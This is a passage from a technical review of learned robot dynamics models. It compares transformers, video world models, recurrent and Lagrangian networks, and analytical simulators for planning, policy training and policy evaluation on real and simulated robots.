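Fast training is still useful. The tracked vehicle's policy learned its task in about ten minutes, so the researchers could adjust the reward and retrain many times a day. But all of these policies transferred only to a simulator, where they read the exact state. A real vehicle would add sensor noise, and any error in Chrono's tyre or soil models would carry over into the network.

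### A frozen transformer and a real biped

The most direct hardware test of a frozen transformer appeared in November 2026. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a TRON 1, a 19 kg robot that falls easily because it walks on two legs with points instead of feet. They gave it two problems outside the conditions of its original training, a 15 kg load on its body and a plastic sheet covered in oil.

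The researchers first trained a policy and a six-layer transformer in simulation. For each problem, they recorded about 30 minutes of real motion using 20 policies, fine-tuned the transformer on these recordings, froze it, and continued training the original policy inside it. The original policy failed all five trials on each problem, while the adapted one succeeded in four of five with the load and all five on the oil.

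A robot's sensors don't directly measure some of the quantities that the reward depends on, such as the speed of its body and the forces on its feet. The transformer has one branch that predicts future sensor readings and is fine-tuned on real data, and another that estimates the unmeasured quantities and stays as it was trained in simulation. With the sensor branch adapted to the load, the error in the estimated forward speed fell from 0.49 to 0.11 m/s on a held-out episode.

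This transformer was trained on its own predictions, which Li and colleagues had found impractical. With an added estimate of the robot's physical properties, it had the lowest error over 100 predicted steps, ahead of the same network trained on single steps and a recurrent network trained on its own predictions. The memory problem was therefore a practical limit of one set-up, not of transformers in general.

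The variety of the training data also mattered. A model trained on recordings of a single good policy predicted steady walking for another policy that collapsed at once in the simulator. With 40,000 steps of data in each case, recordings from one policy led to a final reward of 0.15, where 1 is best, and recordings from 320 versions of the policy led to 0.90.

The length of the rollouts inside the model also affected success. In simulated tests on a slippery floor, policies trained on rollouts of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps succeeded in 87, 94 and 13 percent of trials. The Humvee policies trained on episodes of about 900 model steps without a similar drop in success, probably because a truck, unlike a biped, stays upright by itself.

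It is less certain whether the robot needed a learned model at all, because the hardware trials compared the adapted policy only with the original one. In simulation, Dai and colleagues also tried RMA, which adapts to recent motion, and a conventional simulator whose payload and friction they had fitted to the same recordings. The table gives the percentage of walking segments completed without failure.

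| Method | 15 kg load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 3 | 54 |
| RMA | 70 | 95 |
| Policy trained in the fitted simulator | 96 | 0 |
| Policy adapted in the transformer | 97 | 99 |

With the load, fitting two numbers in an ordinary simulator worked almost as well as adapting a transformer. On the slippery floor, the fitting procedure estimated a friction coefficient of 0.89 instead of the true 0.25, and the policy trained with that value always failed. The transformer worked in both cases without anyone having to choose which physical quantity to adjust.

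### Planning with a transformer on real robots

The policies of Li and colleagues take about a millisecond per step because they don't use the model after training. MPC has to run the model during every control interval, so the model's speed matters as much as its accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues showed in 2024 that a transformer can plan for small cars every 20 milliseconds. In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) reached the same rate with a walking robot, the Unitree Go2, using a laptop with an RTX 4090 graphics chip. An encoder compresses the robot's measurements and a map of the nearby terrain into 64 numbers, and a two-layer transformer predicts how they change over the next 25 steps, or half a second. Two more small transformers estimate the reward during that half-second and the reward expected after it.

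The planner evaluates about 3,600 candidate sequences in 20 milliseconds, improving them over eight rounds of about 450. It can do this because the network is small and predicts all 25 steps in one pass. FlashNeRD, which predicts one step at a time, ran much slower than real time in its climbing test.

The planner ran only five times per second on a UR5e arm that worked from three camera images. The arm's tasks were to insert a peg into a hole and screw a leg into a table.

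Trained only in simulation, the Go2 could not reliably cross a Teflon-covered slope or a stretch of memory foam. Levy and colleagues then collected 15 to 30 minutes of real motion per task and fine-tuned only the dynamics transformer. The fine-tuned model predicted slips on the Teflon where it had previously predicted a firm foothold, and the planner chose different steps. Across the walking and assembly tasks, the method typically scored about twice as high as the alternatives. But the reward networks were still trained only in simulation, which the researchers expect to limit further improvement. Fine-tuning the encoder too made performance collapse, because the reward networks then received inputs unlike those they were trained on.

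As with the biped, success depended on varied training data. In simulated peg insertion, a model trained only on expert motion succeeded 10 percent of the time, and one trained on an equal amount of data that mixed good and bad motion succeeded 90 percent of the time.

### How fast is fast enough?

A controller acts on old information because measuring, computing and sending a command all take time. After a 60-millisecond delay, a cart-pole's falling pole leans a third further than when it was measured.

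The delay a controller can tolerate can be much shorter than the time between commands. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot arm policy that sends a command every 100 milliseconds. The cameras added about 30 milliseconds of delay, processing added 5 and the policy network added 5, for a total of about 40. The arm moved smoothly with this delay. When the researchers raised the network's share to 60 milliseconds, the arm became jittery and performed much worse, although each command was still ready before the next was due.

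A controller with a more accurate model can perform worse than a faster one. *RT-HCP* (2025) compares controllers on a real Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a motor-driven rotating arm and needs a new command every 20 milliseconds. PETS, a planner that uses a group of learned models, made better predictions but took too long to compute its actions and never swung the pendulum up.

Analytical simulators can also plan at these speeds if the task is simple enough. *Reference-Free Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025) cites a planner that simulates 10,000 sequences of 12 steps for a four-legged robot in under 20 milliseconds, with the rhythm of the gait fixed in advance. A small transformer that makes 50 decisions per second is fast enough to be useful but has no clear speed advantage. The main reason to use it is that it can learn effects such as slipping on Teflon from a few minutes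 of motion.

Larger models miss these deadlines by a wide margin. *PointWorld* (2026), which predicts how a scene moves in three dimensions, takes a few seconds to plan 30 steps, and the robot then carries out the plan without revising it. *RynnWorld-4D* (2026) needs about 1.1 seconds on an RTX 5090 to produce ten actions, and its transformer accounts for nearly 90 percent of that time. Meanwhile, the robot carries out actions from the previous cycle, based on images more than a second old. That may be good enough for picking up a stationary object, but a walking robot that slipped would fall before the next plan arrived.

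## Can a model that predicts video steer a robot?

A robot can measure its own joints, but usually no sensor directly measures the position of a cup or the shape of a towel, so the robot has to rely on cameras for tasks with loose objects. Its dynamics model receives images and predicts what the cameras will record after each action, either as images or in a compressed form.

### The state behind the picture

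A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 numbers and still leaves out much of the physical state. A single frame contains no velocities, so most video models receive several past frames. Weight and friction are invisible, and the gripper often hides the point where it touches an object. Distance from the camera is also hard to judge. Suppose a cup 8 cm wide stands half a metre from the camera and appears 40 pixels wide. Moving it 1 cm sideways shifts its image by 5 pixels, but moving it 1 cm farther away makes the image only 0.8 pixels narrower.

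Training on images does not force a network to recover these quantities. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders that tell images apart but omit physical variables needed for planning. Adding a loss on physical quantities improved prediction and planning, especially when data were scarce. *Physical Canvas* (2026), which presents a model of vision and touch, compares how often robot policies succeeded inside the model and on the real robot. Training the model on the physical state as well raised the correlation between the two success rates from 0.60 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The gain was large for test tubes and blocks but minimal for a Rubik's cube, where the version without state information already did about as well as it could.

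### Encoder, predictor and decoder

Most camera-based models have an encoder, which turns each frame into a grid of vectors, and a predictor, often a transformer, which computes the next grid from recent grids and the action. A decoder can turn any grid back into a picture, but a planner may not need the picture.

The grid can be smaller or larger than the image. CLAP, a video generator discussed below, compresses a frame of 552,960 numbers to 11,520, which must hold enough detail to rebuild the picture. V-JEPA 2, from Meta, produces 256 vectors of 1,408 numbers each, nearly twice as many numbers as its input image. It is trained to capture predictable content, such as the path of a moving object, and to ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

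### Planning towards a photograph

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a video encoder on more than a million hours of internet video that contained no robot commands. The encoder learned to predict the vectors of hidden parts of each clip from the visible parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter transformer, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of remotely controlled Franka arms. Each action is the change in the hand's position, orientation and grip from one frame to the next, at four frames per second. The training loss is the sum of the teacher-forced error and the error of a two-step rollout.

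The controller is a form of MPC that needs no reward function. A person supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the planner looks for the action a that minimises

cost(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

Here z is the grid for the current image, s the pose of the hand, P the predicted grid and z_goal the grid for the photograph. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. The planner draws 800 random actions, keeps those with the smallest sums, draws 800 more around them, and continues for ten rounds in total. These 8,000 predictions took 16 seconds per action on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

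The movement with the lowest cost is only roughly the right one. In one reaching task, the correct movement was 10 cm, but the cost was lowest at about 5 cm in the same direction. Replanning at every step can make up for such errors.

Assran and colleagues tested the model zero-shot on Franka arms in two labs absent from the training data, using a single uncalibrated camera. Each success rate in the table is based on 20 trials. Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, also received goal photographs.

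| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

For pick-and-place, the robot needed the extra help of three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. It switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. Planning all 18 steps took almost five minutes.

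The team also fine-tuned Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, on similar robot data. Planning each action with Cosmos took four minutes, even though the planner tried only a tenth as many candidates. The robot reached the target position in 80 percent of trials but never completed a pick-and-place, which may be partly because the planner tried fewer candidates.

The camera's position also mattered, because V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer from the image which direction a command such as "forward" refers to, and this is ambiguous when the robot's base is out of view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

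### Longer plans and larger models

Distance to a goal photograph is misleading when the robot first has to move away from the goal. To put a cup on the far side of a table, the hand must go to the cup first. Given only the goal photograph, V-JEPA 2-AC failed every pick-and-place trial in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026).

The same study added a slower model that predicts jumps of up to about four seconds. It summarises a whole stretch of motion in four learned numbers, so the planner has far fewer possibilities to search. The planner finds a sequence of jumps that ends near the goal, and the predicted state after the first jump becomes the target for the original fast model. This raised success to 70 percent for a cup and 60 percent for a box, over 50 trials each. The policy π0.5, which received its instructions in words, reached 68 and 36 percent. The new rates are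 no better than those V-JEPA 2-AC achieved with three photographs, but the method now needs only one. Many of the remaining failures came from imprecise perception, including errors in depth.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, tested whether larger models plan better. They trained transformers of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 types of robot, including 6,692 hours with recorded actions, on top of an improved frozen encoder. The prediction error L on held-out data followed

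L(C) = A · C^(α − γ ln C) + E

where C is the computation used for training, E is the error that no amount of computation removes, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. The curve also predicted the error of models well beyond the sizes used to fit it. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters could solve simulated tasks that involved handling objects and moving away from the goal first. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. On a real Franka arm, success at grasping, lifting and pick-and-place also rose with size.

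Rollout error predicted planning success well, so a team can compare models before using a robot. Larger networks help, but they slow down each of the planner's many predictions.

### CLAP: one video generator for many robots

*CLAP* (Liu and Shorinwa, 2026) trains video generators on recordings of several robots and of human hands. Most video models that take actions as input work for only one robot, but CLAP covers several by describing an action as the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand, scaled to the same range for every robot. Human videos lack these labels, so one version first learns from 32-number codes that another network infers from pairs of frames, then switches to hand positions. The generator is a convolutional network with attention layers, not a pure transformer.

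Liu and Shorinwa scored the videos mainly by their resemblance to real ones. One measure was PSNR, in decibels, where higher is better and 20 means a typical pixel error of a tenth of the brightness range. On the DROID recordings of Franka arms, CLAP scored 19.1 and Ctrl-World, a model built only for that robot, scored 18.9. The difference is tiny compared with the variation between videos. On Bridge, another set of recordings, CLAP scored 23.7 and a single-robot model scored 25.7, but fine-tuning CLAP closed most of the gap. Three quarters of CLAP's training data came from DROID, so these results are weak evidence of how well it handles robots with little data. After fine-tuning on a G1 humanoid, it scored only 15.2.

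Absolute hand positions worked better than changes in position (18.8 against 16.8 on DROID). Small errors add up over a sequence of changes, while an absolute position gives the model a fresh reference at every frame.

In the robot experiments, two existing policies, π0.5 and MolmoAct-2, each proposed two actions. CLAP generated a video of each outcome, and the language model GPT-5 mini scored the videos. The robot carried out the action whose video scored highest, and then the process repeated. The table gives success rates over 20 trials per task.

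| Task | MolmoAct-2 | π0.5 | Choice with CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a measuring tape | 75% | 40% | 80% |
| Pick up a toy fish | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Pick up a red lobster | 20% | 90% | 95% |
| Pick up a box | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fold a towel | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average was 90 percent with CLAP, 76 with π0.5 and 69 with MolmoAct-2. Using the better policy for each task would have given 83 percent, so about half of the gain over π0.5 comes from recognising which policy has understood the instruction. That is fairly easy to judge, because a hand moving towards the wrong object is obvious in a video. The experiment did not include a planner that picked among the four proposals at random, so it is hard to say how much the video predictions contributed.

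CLAP took 1.5 to 3.2 seconds to predict each set of 11 frames, depending on the graphics processor. Liu and Shorinwa acknowledge that it invents events near the edges of its training data and does not yet replace a well-tuned physics simulator.

### A simulator in three dimensions

Video generators predict flat images, so their predictions for two camera views of the same scene can contradict each other. *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with the 3D World Simulator. Several depth cameras supply a cloud of coloured points, which an encoder compresses into a coarse three-dimensional grid. A network with convolutions and attention predicts the next grid from five past grids and the robot's action. A decoder then predicts the readings of touch sensors in the robot's fingers and turns the grid into small coloured blobs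 that can be drawn from any viewpoint. To limit the build-up of errors over time, the researchers added noise to past grids and trained the model on gradually longer sequences of its own predictions.

The model was trained on about two hours of data for each of six tasks with a two-armed robot, such as folding cloth, threading rope and inserting a plug. The table compares 200-step rollouts. Chamfer distance measures how far the predicted points lie from the nearest true points and vice versa, so lower is better.

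| Model | PSNR | Chamfer distance, whole scene | Chamfer distance, objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D World Simulator | 23.2 | 7.7 | 11.5 |
| Robot4DGen (video) | 20.6 | 10.4 | 16.0 |
| Cosmos (video) | 18.5 | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| ParticleFormer (moving points) | not measured | 13.8 | 20.2 |

The 3D World Simulator had about 28 percent less error on objects than the best video model. It predicts 50 steps per second on an RTX 5090, fast enough for a person to operate the simulated arms live.

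The project page for the online demo warns that if users push the arms somewhere absent from the training data, "the cloth will look strange". The same problem of new states can arise when the model is used to test a policy. The policy may move the arms to such places, and the model will still produce a picture of what happens there.

### Do the videos obey physics?

A predicted video can resemble the real one and still get the motion wrong. Wang and colleagues trained their model, the 3D World Simulator, on a large set of soft objects and tested it on unfamiliar ones. It predicted shapes more accurately than ParticleFormer (an error of 12.1 mm against 13.4 mm), but its images were worse (a PSNR of 14.8 against 15.6). ParticleFormer moves a ready-made picture of the object, while the 3D World Simulator has to generate the object's appearance. Ranking the two by image quality would favor the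 model with less accurate geometry.

It is still unclear whether video generators capture physical laws reliably enough to help with planning, according to *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which cites 2024 work by Kang and colleagues. The video generators in the study of swinging lamps got some of the physics right and some of it wrong.

For robots, the most damaging error is a success that never happened. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested this with 240 action sequences from four policies on simulated two-armed tasks. The researchers knew from the simulator which attempts had succeeded, and people judged the generated videos of the same attempts. Earlier video models tended to show a completed grasp where the gripper had missed. The line that best fits their results is

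predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

For a policy that succeeds 10 percent of the time, the estimated success rate is about 18 percent. For one that succeeds 90 percent of the time, the estimate is about 91 percent, so it is mainly weak policies that are overestimated. A likely reason is that robot recordings contain many more successful attempts than failures. After training designed to make the video follow the commanded action, the average error in the estimated success rate fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *ProWorld* (2026) reduces the same error by adding simulated failures to the training data.

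### Training data and decisions on the robot

These errors matter least when the video is used to generate training data, because the model has to be accurate mainly along the paths that a demonstrator takes, and a trial on the real robot can reveal whether the resulting policy works. Wang and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations inside the 3D World Simulator and 100 on the real robot for each of three tasks, and trained four kinds of policy on each set. On the real robot, policies trained only on the simulated data performed about as well as those trained on the real data.

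Reinforcement learning inside a video model demands more of the model, because the policy tries actions that no demonstrator took and can learn to exploit the model's errors. Liu and Shorinwa used it to raise a policy's success rate at putting a carrot in a bowl from 80 to 88 percent, but that is only two more successes in 25 trials.

Choosing actions online is the most demanding use. The model has to predict correctly how the outcomes of several possible actions would differ in the robot's current scene, and finish before the robot has to act. CLAP only had to distinguish between a few very different proposals. V-JEPA 2-AC had to compare movements that differed by centimetres, which took thousands of predictions per action. Even at the 3D World Simulator's 50 steps per second, 8,000 predictions run one after another would take 160 seconds. Running many in parallel would help, but none of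 these systems yet reacts quickly enough to catch a slipping object.

### Ranking policies before real trials

Testing a policy on a real robot costs hours of labour, and a general-purpose policy needs tests in many settings (*Robotic Video World Models* (2026) surveys the attempts to move them into video models). Ranking needs whole episodes, including realistic failures, but it can tolerate a constant bias. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) measures agreement by

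ρ = Corr(S_real, S_model)

where S_real and S_model are the success rates of the same policies on the robot and in the model. If three policies succeed in 20, 50 and 80 percent of real trials and in 40, 65 and 90 percent of generated ones, the correlation is exactly 1, although every predicted rate is too high. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both video models tested made the tasks look easier than they were, but one preserved the differences between policies better.

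| Model | Comparison | Correlation with real success |
|---|---|---|
| *PlayWorld* (2026) | 20 real and 50 generated trials per policy | 0.88 |
| ProWorld | 3 policies on 4 tasks | 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) | 6 policies, 90 sessions each | 0.98 |

The highest figure comes from an easier test. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the model received the policy's whole sequence of actions along with the starting image. In ProWorld, the policy chose each action from the images the model had just generated, so an error in one image could affect everything that followed. ProWorld's test is closer to what an engineer needs, because an untested policy's actions are not known in advance.

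A person or a model also has to judge whether each generated attempt succeeded. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* uses GPT-5 for this, so GPT-5's mistakes affect the success rate. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) checked its automatic judge against human labels on 48 real episodes before using it on generated ones.

A high correlation mostly shows that a model can separate good policies from bad ones. With 20 real trials each, two policies with true success rates of 60 and 70 percent will often finish in the wrong order even on the robot, so those trials can't show whether a video model would rank them correctly. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the video. Engineers most want to rank new policies,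 which are also the most likely to do either.

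## How do transformers compare with physics equations and other networks?

A transformer that models the motion of a robot's own body competes with equations that engineers already know how to write, and with simpler networks. Besides accuracy, engineers care how much data each model needs, how fast it runs, whether long rollouts stay stable and how easily someone can find a mistake in it. A November 2026 study measured several of these on a single robot, and the transformer did badly.

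### A soft arm that settles

In *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics* (2026), Kaundinya, Zheng and colleagues modelled a 30-centimetre silicone arm that bends when air inflates its internal chambers. Cameras record the positions of its tip and midpoint, so the measured state has six numbers. The action is the air pressure in each of five chambers. No simulator reproduces this arm faithfully, so every model had to learn from data collected on the hardware.

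Their own model relies on the fact that, under constant pressures, the arm swings for a while and then settles into one shape. The team held 400 random combinations of pressures for 20 seconds each, which took 2.2 hours in total. A cubic polynomial fitted to the final positions gives the resting shape s̄(a) for any pressures a, and the swings before the arm settles give the dynamics.

A soft body can deform in endlessly many ways, but most of these movements die out fast. Three slow vibrations remain, two sideways and one lengthwise, and each takes two numbers to describe. The arm's state therefore soon lies close to a six-dimensional surface within the space of all its possible states, and the model has to describe only the motion along that surface:

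r′ = R(r, s̄(a))

s = W(r, s̄(a)) + s̄(a)

Here r contains the six coordinates on the surface, R is a polynomial that gives their rate of change, and W is a polynomial that converts them back into positions. The model has 6,924 parameters.

The comparison covered the reduced model, two feedforward networks (MLPs), a recurrent network and a transformer. The recurrent network and the transformer each read 32 past steps and predicted the next eight, and both were trained on their own predictions, as in the Robotic World Model. All four networks learned from as much recorded motion as the reduced model, but with pressures that varied randomly over the full range. The test compared each model's predictions with the arm's response to 50 new random pressure sequences.

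| Model | Parameters | Time to learn | Predictions on new sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced model | 6,924 | 5 minutes | Lowest average error |
| Recurrent network | 4.8 million | 13 hours | Good in one half of the workspace, worse elsewhere |
| Transformer | 1.7 million | 100 hours | Larger errors throughout the workspace |
| Two MLPs | Not compared | Not compared | Very poor, sometimes diverging |

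In separate tests, the reduced model's normalised error was 9 percent after sudden pressure changes and 3 percent for a repeating pattern.

Kaundinya and colleagues also trained a policy inside each of the three stable models and ran the policies on the real arm to trace a figure eight and squares with its tip. The policy trained in the reduced model had 40 percent less tracking error than the best policy trained in a neural network. Its training took three hours, and the team estimates that the same training on the hardware would have taken three years.

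### Did the transformer get a fair chance?

Kaundinya and colleagues blame the networks' results on the small dataset, which is plausible because the reduced model assumes that the arm settles, while the networks have to learn this from 2.2 hours of motion. Xu and colleagues trained their transformer on about 46 hours of motion for a simulated cart-pole, a much simpler system. Dai and colleagues adapted their transformer to a real biped using only half an hour of real motion per problem, but they had already trained it in a simulator.

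The transformer lost to a recurrent network that had the same data and almost three times as many parameters, so a shortage of data doesn't fully explain the result. The transformer's long window may have hurt it. The arm's behavior depended little on its past beyond its current motion, so most of the 32 steps added noise that the transformer had to ignore. Trying many settings is also slow when a run takes 100 hours. The study used only two hours of recordings, so it is good evidence about which model to choose with that much data but weak evidence about what a transformer could achieve with twenty hours.

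The reduced model is limited by its assumption that commands change slowly compared with the arm's vibrations. Tracking got slightly worse as the target moved faster. The method does not carry over directly to a walking robot, because the robot has no resting shape for each command and its feet strike the ground.

### Memory or attention?

A recurrent network has a memory of fixed size, so it can use old information only if every update preserves it. A transformer can use any row in its window directly, but needs more computation as the window grows. State-space networks such as Mamba also keep a memory, but they update it linearly, with coefficients that depend on the input. The linear form lets them process a whole training sequence in parallel, which an ordinary recurrent network can't do.

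The cleanest recent comparison on a real arm is in *NeuralActuator* (Dou, Onyemelukwe et al., 2026). Its transformer models the low-cost motors of a small arm, whose torque is hard to calculate from the current because of friction, play in the gears and heat. The transformer takes nine time steps of commands, positions and motor readings and predicts the torque at each joint and the force on the hand. A simulator then uses the torques to compute how the arm moves. The team replaced the transformer with three other networks of about the same size (1.4 million parameters) and compared rollouts of 500 steps, or about eight seconds. The joint errors below are averages over the arm's four joints.

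| Network | Joint error | Force error |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 4.0° | 0.47 N |
| LSTM | 4.2° | 0.43 N |
| GRU | 1.8° | 0.49 N |
| Transformer | 2.2° | 0.23 N |

The transformer halved the force error, but the GRU predicted the motion slightly better. The rollouts also used recorded motor readings. Dou and colleagues point out that the model can't predict the readings that untried commands would produce, so a planner can't yet use it to compare candidate actions.

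Other studies differ on which network is best. A transformer beat recurrent networks in tests by Xu and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues, while a GRU did best in the Robotic World Model, where the transformer was trained in a less suitable way. Transformers seem to do better with plenty of simulated data, and recurrent networks with a few hours of recordings, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

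State-space networks such as Mamba are promising mainly for speed. In *RoboDreamer* (2026), which compares humanoid policies with nearly equal numbers of parameters, the Mamba policy had about 2 percent less tracking error than the transformer and took less than half as long to compute an action. These are policies, though, and there is less evidence on state-space networks as dynamics models. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) tests a Mamba model inside MPC, including a run on real hardware, but compares it with a transformer only on the Van der Pol oscillator, a textbook system with two state variables.

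### Networks with mechanics built in

A Lagrangian neural network learns energies and leaves the motion to a formula. If q stands for the joint angles and q̇ for their velocities, the kinetic energy is ½ q̇ᵀM(q)q̇, where M is the inertia, and the potential energy is V(q). A network outputs M and V for any posture, and differentiating them gives the equation of motion:

M(q) q̈ + c(q, q̇) + ∇V(q) = τ + Q

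Here q̈ is the acceleration, c follows from M, τ is the motor torque and Q the friction. For a single pendulum, the network only has to learn M = ml² and V = −mgl cos θ, and the formula then produces

ml² θ″ + mgl sin θ = τ

Early versions left friction out. Later ones let a second network supply Q freely, but that network can then take over part of gravity's role or add energy to the system. Seabourne and Cicirello (2026), in *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, prevent both by writing the friction as

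Q = −D(q, q̇) q̇

and constructing D so that this force always opposes the motion and disappears at rest. The rate of change of the learned energy E is then

dE/dt = q̇ᵀτ − q̇ᵀD q̇

Without motor torque, the energy can only fall, so a long rollout can't make a double pendulum swing ever faster, apart from small time-stepping errors, though it may still put the pendulum in the wrong place. Black-box transformers such as NeRD don't guarantee that energy behaves this way.

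Seabourne and Cicirello trained their network on less than a minute of motion from a real double pendulum (five recordings of 11.7 seconds), and on 67 minutes from a six-joint KUKA industrial arm. It predicted better than earlier Lagrangian networks and was competitive with an unstructured network. The built-in physics helped most in unfamiliar states and when data were scarce. It also makes the model easier to check, because an engineer can look at the learned inertia, potential energy and friction separately. The researchers could also turn these terms into short formulas that are faster to evaluate than the network.

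The friction term depends only on the present position and velocity, so it can't represent friction that depends on what the joint did before. Cheap gears and air-filled muscles have that kind of friction, so a network that takes a history as input has an advantage there. Neither test involved contact.

Trinh, Geist and colleagues (2025) show in *Newtonian and Lagrangian Neural Networks* how much the result depends on friction. They recorded a 1,250 kg industrial robot and had each model predict the motor torque from the motion. The table gives the root-mean-square error averaged over the first four joints, where friction is large. Torques are scaled to run from −1 to 1.

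| Model | Error, joints 1–4 | Error, joint 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook equations with simple fitted friction | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Lagrangian network (LNN) | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| MLP | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Lagrangian network (DeLaN) | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| LSTM | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| LNN plus an MLP | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Textbook equations plus an MLP | 0.04 | 0.44 |

The LSTM, which had no built-in physics, beat both plain Lagrangian networks because those networks have no separate friction term. The best model kept the textbook equations and used a small network only for what they missed. On the fifth joint, all the networks did about equally badly.

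The survey *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026) reports several studies in which Lagrangian networks were more accurate than MLPs and needed less data. *Investigating Lagrangian Neural Networks for Infinite Horizon Planning in Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) likewise found that Lagrangian networks learned a four-legged robot's dynamics from fewer samples than an unstructured network, although their growing number of parameters makes them hard to scale up. An MLP is a fairly weak baseline, though, because it has less information than a network that sees past steps. Lagrangian networks have also been tested less as training environments. In *Integrating Lagrangian Neural Networks into the Dyna Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Das, Kumar and colleagues used one to give a policy extra training, but only in simulation.

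### Transformers that leave the equations in place

A transformer can also help an analytical simulator without replacing it. One way is to read a robot's motion and estimate the numbers that the simulator needs. Elseiagy, Alemayoh and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Dynamic Parameter Learning of manipulator robots*, generated 8,192 simulated arms with the same link lengths and joint axes but different link thicknesses, shapes, centres of mass and friction. Their transformer received about four seconds of joint positions, velocities and torques and had to output the physical parameters in

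M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) q̇ + G(q) + μ_c sign(q̇) + μ_v q̇ = τ

where C q̇ collects the effects of the arm's own motion and G those of gravity, μ_c is Coulomb friction, a constant drag, and μ_v is viscous friction, which grows with speed. On validation data, R² was 0.86 overall but varied widely between parameters. The table gives the range over the arm's joints or links.

| Parameter | R² |
|---|---|
| Mass | 0.97 to 0.99 |
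| Inertia | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Centre of mass | 0.24 to 0.86 |
| Coulomb friction | 0.45 to 0.91 |
| Viscous friction | −0.19 to 0.88 |

For viscous friction on two joints near the base, the estimates were worse than guessing the average. The method thus works best for properties like mass, which engineers least need it to estimate. Elseiagy and colleagues note that mass is fairly easy to measure and stays the same, whereas friction changes with temperature and wear. The high scores for inertia may also partly reflect how the arms were generated, since a thicker link is both heavier and harder to turn. That relationship would no longer hold for a real arm that picks up a load.

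Parameter estimates are easy to check, since an engineer can weigh a link or reject a negative friction coefficient. The simulator's long-term behaviour is also as stable as its equations. But the equations must already include the relevant effects. For example, no value of the friction coefficients μ_c and μ_v can describe a gear with play in it.

Serifi, Knoop and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-based Neural Augmentation of Robot Simulation Representations*, a study from Disney Research and ETH Zurich, correct the simulator's output instead:

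corrected state = simulated state + Δs

The network predicts a correction, Δs, from the recent simulated states and forces. The team recorded 600 random 30-second movements on a small humanoid fixed at the pelvis, and tested the corrections on movements designed by artists. The best version combined attention with an LSTM.

| Correction | Motor angle error | Body position error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48° | 8.7 mm |
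| LSTM only | 1.50° | 2.8 mm |
| Attention only | 0.26° | 1.9 mm |
| Attention and LSTM | 0.24° | 1.9 mm |

Using the LSTM without attention tripled the motor error on these 30-second movements. The same network corrected each motor separately, whichever joint it drove, and this helped with new robots. On a different two-legged robot with the same type of motor, the correction reduced the largest errors from about 3 degrees to about 1. A network that corrected all the motors together did as well on the training robot but barely helped when the team fixed the humanoid by its foot.

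Corrections to the positions of body parts did not transfer between robots. The method also does not prevent corrections from pulling two connected parts slightly away from their joint, although Serifi and colleagues saw only small separations. Because corrections are applied after the simulation has run, a bad one can't destabilise the simulator. But if a real robot slips while the simulated one keeps walking, the network has to correct a growing difference between them. The study did not test such cases because all of its robots were fixed to a support.

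### Weak baselines and speed

The results of such comparisons depend on how strong the baselines are. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 76 articles on fluid equations in which a learned solver outperformed a standard numerical method, usually on speed. They judged that 60 of these articles (79 percent) used a weak baseline.

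McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for comparing learned solvers fairly with standard ones. The methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver can also run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. The standard method must also be an efficient one for the problem. When they repeated ten results with stronger baselines, the standard method did better in seven. One learned solver's reported speed-up fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold, and another solver that had been reported as faster was ten times slower.

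The review left out solid mechanics and ordinary differential equations, which cover most robot simulation, so its 79 percent figure is not direct evidence about robots. The rules still apply, because a robot simulator can also be made faster with longer time steps, fewer sweeps over the contacts or simpler shapes, and thousands of copies of it can run on a GPU.

The 58,400-fold speed-up for the tracked vehicle comes from comparing 2,048 copies of a network with a single detailed simulation, which breaks both rules. A fairer comparison would use a simplified vehicle model with about the same error as the network, running on the same GPU. FlashNeRD's comparison with MuJoCo Warp is much stronger, because both ran on a GPU and led to about equally good policies. A stricter test would also loosen MuJoCo Warp's settings until its policies began to get worse.

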